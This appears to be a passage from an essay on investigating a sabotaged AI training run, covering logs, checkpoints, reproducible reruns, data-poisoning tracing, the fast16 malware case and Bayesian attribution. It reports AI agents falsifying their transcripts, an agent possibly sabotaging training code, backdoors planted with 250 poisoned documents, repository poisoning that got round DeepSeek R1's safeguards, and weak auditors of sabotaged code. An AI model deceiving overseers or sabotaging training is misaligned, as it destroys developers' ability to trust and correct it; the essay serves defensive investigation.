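The fourth explanation is becoming more plausible as developers give agents more of their work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models companies use internally often have access to training systems, security controls and private code. It treats misbehaving AI and malicious insiders as separate threats, and warns that either could corrupt the training of later models.

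An AI agent may work with an employee's permissions, so its changes can appear under that employee's name. Banerjee and Aarne mention that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. If one of those changes had damaged a training run, his name on it would have given investigators little evidence of whether he had read it.

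Delaney and colleagues leave out mistakes a model makes because a task is too hard for it. That is reasonable in a guide to reporting deliberate risks, but an investigator has to consider these mistakes, because an agent that breaks the training code through incompetence might make exactly the same change as one that meant to do damage. The incompetent agent belongs under the first explanation.

### What to secure first

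Investigators should start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. This is usually the checkpoints, which take up so much storage that companies often delete older ones automatically. Testing checkpoints from before and after the decline can show when the damage began. If every checkpoint after the first damaged one is also damaged, investigators can halve the range with each test and find the first damaged checkpoint among 64 in six tests. The date excludes anyone who had no access at that time, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

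The code history records each change, the account that made it and who approved it. If nobody changed the code or settings in the relevant period, a hardware fault or a problem in the data becomes more likely. The history can also help distinguish sabotage from a mistake, because a change that does something quite different from its description is more suspicious than a misplaced decimal point. Investigators should check that the job ran the code in the history, since an engineer may start a job from a private copy.

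Job logs record which machines took part and what errors they reported. A series of memory errors on one machine just before the decline would be good evidence of a fault. Access logs record which account signed in, from which device and by what method, so they are the best evidence for telling whether Elena or an outsider was responsible. A sign-in from an unfamiliar device while Elena was using her own would suggest a stolen account. To tell whether Elena or an agent was responsible, investigators need the agent's transcript and the record of commands it issued. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts, so investigators should compare the transcript with logs that the agent could not change.

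Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators confidential reports on how many people have each level of access, what monitoring is in place and what security violations have occurred. After an incident, investigators could use such a report to see how many people could have changed the training code, and the company would have written it before suspecting Elena.

Data provenance is the record of where each piece of training data came from, when it arrived and who approved it. It can reveal a fifth explanation, in which the attacker never touched the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around some of the model's safeguards. An attack like that would leave nothing in the company's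 access logs, and Elena's change would be a coincidence. Provenance records would lead investigators to the repository, but investigators would need the hosting company's records to learn who controlled it. An employee could also have posted the text there.

Door records mainly help tell Elena apart from someone else using her desk or account. If the commands came from a computer in the office while she was abroad, she probably didn't type them. The records are almost no help in telling her apart from an agent, which can work under her account whether or not she is in the building.

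Investigators should copy the records before interviewing anyone, because a guilty person who learns of the inquiry may delete evidence. They should hold the interviews soon afterward, since memories fade. Elena may be able to give a reason for the change that investigators can check, such as a colleague's request or an experiment she had planned. They should ask for her reason before showing her the logs, so that she can't fit her account to them. Interviews are often the best way to separate a mistake from sabotage, but they only work if somebody tells the truth or a lie that investigators can disprove.

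### Repeating the run from a checkpoint

Investigators can also test an explanation by repeating part of the run on different machines. They restore the last good checkpoint, load the same code and feed in the same data in the same order. If the model doesn't get worse again, the cause was more likely a defective chip or something somebody did during the run. If it does, the cause is probably in the code or the data, and they can undo Elena's change and repeat the same stretch. If the model no longer gets worse, her change was responsible.

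This establishes what caused the damage but not whether it was intended, because a harmful line of code has the same effect whether the person who wrote it was malicious or tired.

Repeating a run is also expensive. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one day on 16,000 GPUs costs $768,000. Investigators can reduce the cost by repeating only the hours around the decline, which is another reason to keep checkpoints close together.

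The main scientific difficulty is that a repeated training run may not match the original even when nothing is wrong. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In one common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't store the extra digit. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. GPUs working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

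Investigators therefore need to know how much healthy repeats differ from one another, because the smaller the damage is relative to that variation, the more repeats they need to confirm it. Suppose the coding scores of healthy repeats have a standard deviation of half a point. If the suspicious change seems to lower the score by three points, a few repeats would be enough to check. If it seems to lower the score by only 0.4 points, investigators would need about 13 repeats with the change and 13 without it before the difference reached twice its standard error, the usual rough test of whether a result could be chance.

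A company can avoid much of this by designing its system to repeat calculations exactly. Google said in 2023 that it had done so for Gemini, and that it used exact repeats to find defective chips. In such a system, any difference between the original and the repeat is evidence that something interfered with one of them.

Outsiders who use different hardware have more difficulty repeating a training run exactly. In 2024, Megha Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford University did it across three types of GPU by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how the first machine rounded borderline results. The larger of their two models had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), while the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion, about 3,500 times as many.

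Investigators can rerun an agent's work, just as they can rerun a training run. If they put the agent back in the same situation 300 times and it never makes the damaging change, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it does so less than 1 per cent of the time. But a company that runs thousands of agents a day should still expect to see some behaviour that occurs only once in a thousand runs, so the test makes the agent a less likely culprit without clearing it.

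### Tracing poisoned data and altered code

If the repeats suggest that the training data was at fault, investigators have to find the harmful part. In 2022 Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a method for this. It starts from one piece of misbehaviour, sorts the training examples into groups, and tests whether the model would still misbehave if it had not learned from a particular group. It rules out groups that were not responsible until only the responsible ones remain. In tests on image classifiers and malware detectors, more than 98 per cent of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found almost 97 per cent of all the poisoned examples.

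Those results may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and learn from much more data. The method also needs the complete training data and a known case of misbehaviour to start from. More recent research suggests that the harmful part of the training data can be tiny. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers planted a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, and that the larger models did not need more. Another study of 24 models found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly.

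Reading a random sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal poisoning. If 250 of 250 million documents were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. Investigators can use provenance records to narrow the search, for instance to everything that arrived from a new source in the month before the model's performance declined.

Altered code is also easy to miss. In 2026 Redwood Research published ASMR-Bench, a test built from nine machine-learning research projects. Versions of the projects were altered to produce misleading results while still appearing to follow the published method, and auditors had to find the changes. AI models and people assisted by AI both struggled. The best auditor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated an altered project as more suspicious than an unaltered one 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.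 Its first suggested repair was right in 42 per cent of cases. AI models were worse than people at making the alterations, but equally capable auditors still missed some of the ones they made.

An auditor with that record provides fairly weak evidence. If its suspicion scores for altered and unaltered projects follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of unaltered projects would flag about 41 per cent of altered ones. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise a 1 per cent probability of sabotage to only about 4 per cent. Newer models may do better. But even if an auditor finds the harmful line, a careless engineer could have written it by mistake.

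### The fast16 malware

Sabotage that resembles a software fault can go unnoticed for years. In *fast16* (2026), the American security firm SentinelOne describes malware, apparently built in 2005, that altered the results of engineering calculations while the software running them seemed to work normally. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, somebody uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019 but could not work out its purpose until he and a colleague analysed it with AI.

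The code alone showed that the sabotage was deliberate, because it searched for particular programs and changed their results, which no accident would explain. It was also enough to work out most of the method more than 20 years after the build date. That date comes mainly from timestamps, which people can forge, but the malware's design suits the Windows computers of that period.

It took a second firm's analysis to establish what the malware targeted. SentinelOne compared the malware with a large collection of old software and suggested three engineering programs it might have attacked, while acknowledging that it had not identified every target. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. It also found that the malware interfered only with simulations of explosions, almost certainly of nuclear weapons.

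The victim's identity is less certain. The physicist David Albright, whose institute worked with Symantec, told Zero Day that the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, but he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are "certain" the target was Iran, which goes further than Albright did. His institute's analysis, carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, describes Iran in its title only as "a credible target".

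The best clue to who made fast16 comes from a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools included a list of other people's malware that NSA operators might come across, with advice on whether to withdraw. For fast16, the advice was that there was "nothing to see here" and to carry on. That suggests the NSA knew of the malware and didn't consider it hostile. Zero Day claims only that the maker was likely the NSA itself, another American agency or an ally such as Israel. The leak is useful evidence because the NSA wrote the entry for its own staff and never meant to publish it.

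The Chinese security firm Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* praises SentinelOne's technical work but describes its publication as part of an American campaign to intimidate opponents in the Middle East. Even if that were true, it would not make the analysis wrong. Antiy's objection about dates is stronger. SentinelOne said fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but Antiy and Zero Day both point out that preparations for the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges were already under way in 2005.

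Nobody outside the operation seems to know when the makers of fast16 released it, which computers it reached or whether its victims discovered it. Symantec found that fast16 could attack up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that its makers had apparently added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users noticed odd results, blamed the software and went back to the older version, but it calls this evidence anecdotal. Confirming the explanation would require the users' own records, which no investigator has published.

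SentinelOne thinks a check on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage. But fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating a calculation on one of them could have given the same wrong answer. Similarly, if an AI company repeated a damaged run on the system where the damage occurred, the repeat would reproduce the fault, and engineers might blame the model's design. At least one repeat should therefore use separate machines and a fresh copy of the software from a trusted source.

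### When sabotage is probable but the suspect's guilt is not

In Elena's case, if one in 100 declines of this kind is sabotage, the prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 99. The figures in this example are invented.

Investigators find that the change to the training code skipped the usual review. They estimate that this happens in 50 per cent of sabotage cases and 5 per cent of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. They also find that the job's log is missing, which they expect in 60 per cent of sabotage cases and 3 per cent of innocent ones, a ratio of 20. If the two items are independent, the calculation is

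1/99 × 10 × 20 = 200/99

The odds are about 2 to 1, so the probability of sabotage is about 67 per cent.

But the skipped review and the missing log may share an innocent cause. An engineer making an urgent repair might skip the review and then restart the job in a way that overwrites its log. Suppose the log is missing for 20 per cent of innocent changes that skipped review. Once investigators know about the skipped review, the missing log has a ratio of only 60 to 20, or 3. The odds become 30 to 99, and the probability of sabotage falls to about 23 per cent.

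The prior matters just as much. If one such decline in 1,000 is sabotage, the two independent items of evidence put the probability of sabotage at only 17 per cent, but if one in 20 is, they put it at 91 per cent. Since nobody knows the true rate, investigators should report the result for several priors.

Even if 67 per cent is right, it is the probability that somebody sabotaged the run, not that Elena did. Investigators still have to divide it among the people and agents who could have used her account. Suppose they give Elena 45 per cent of it, an outsider 30 per cent and an AI agent 25 per cent. They then learn that the change came from Elena's laptop. They judge this to be a fifth as likely if an outsider was responsible as under any other explanation.

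| Explanation | Probability after the first two items | Probability after the laptop evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or honest mistake | 33 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Sabotage by Elena | 30 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Sabotage by an outsider using her account | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Sabotage by an AI agent under her account | 17 per cent | 20 per cent |

After the first two items, sabotage is twice as likely as an innocent cause, but an innocent cause is still more likely than sabotage by Elena. The company would have good reason to suspend the account, restore an earlier checkpoint and keep investigating, but not to dismiss Elena.

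The laptop evidence makes sabotage by Elena more likely, but it also makes an honest mistake by her more likely, because she would have used her own laptop in either case. If other records then ruled out an agent completely, the probability that she had sabotaged the run would rise to about 45 per cent, still below the 49 per cent for a fault or mistake. To raise that probability much further, investigators would need evidence of intent, such as a message about the plan or an explanation from Elena that the records prove false.
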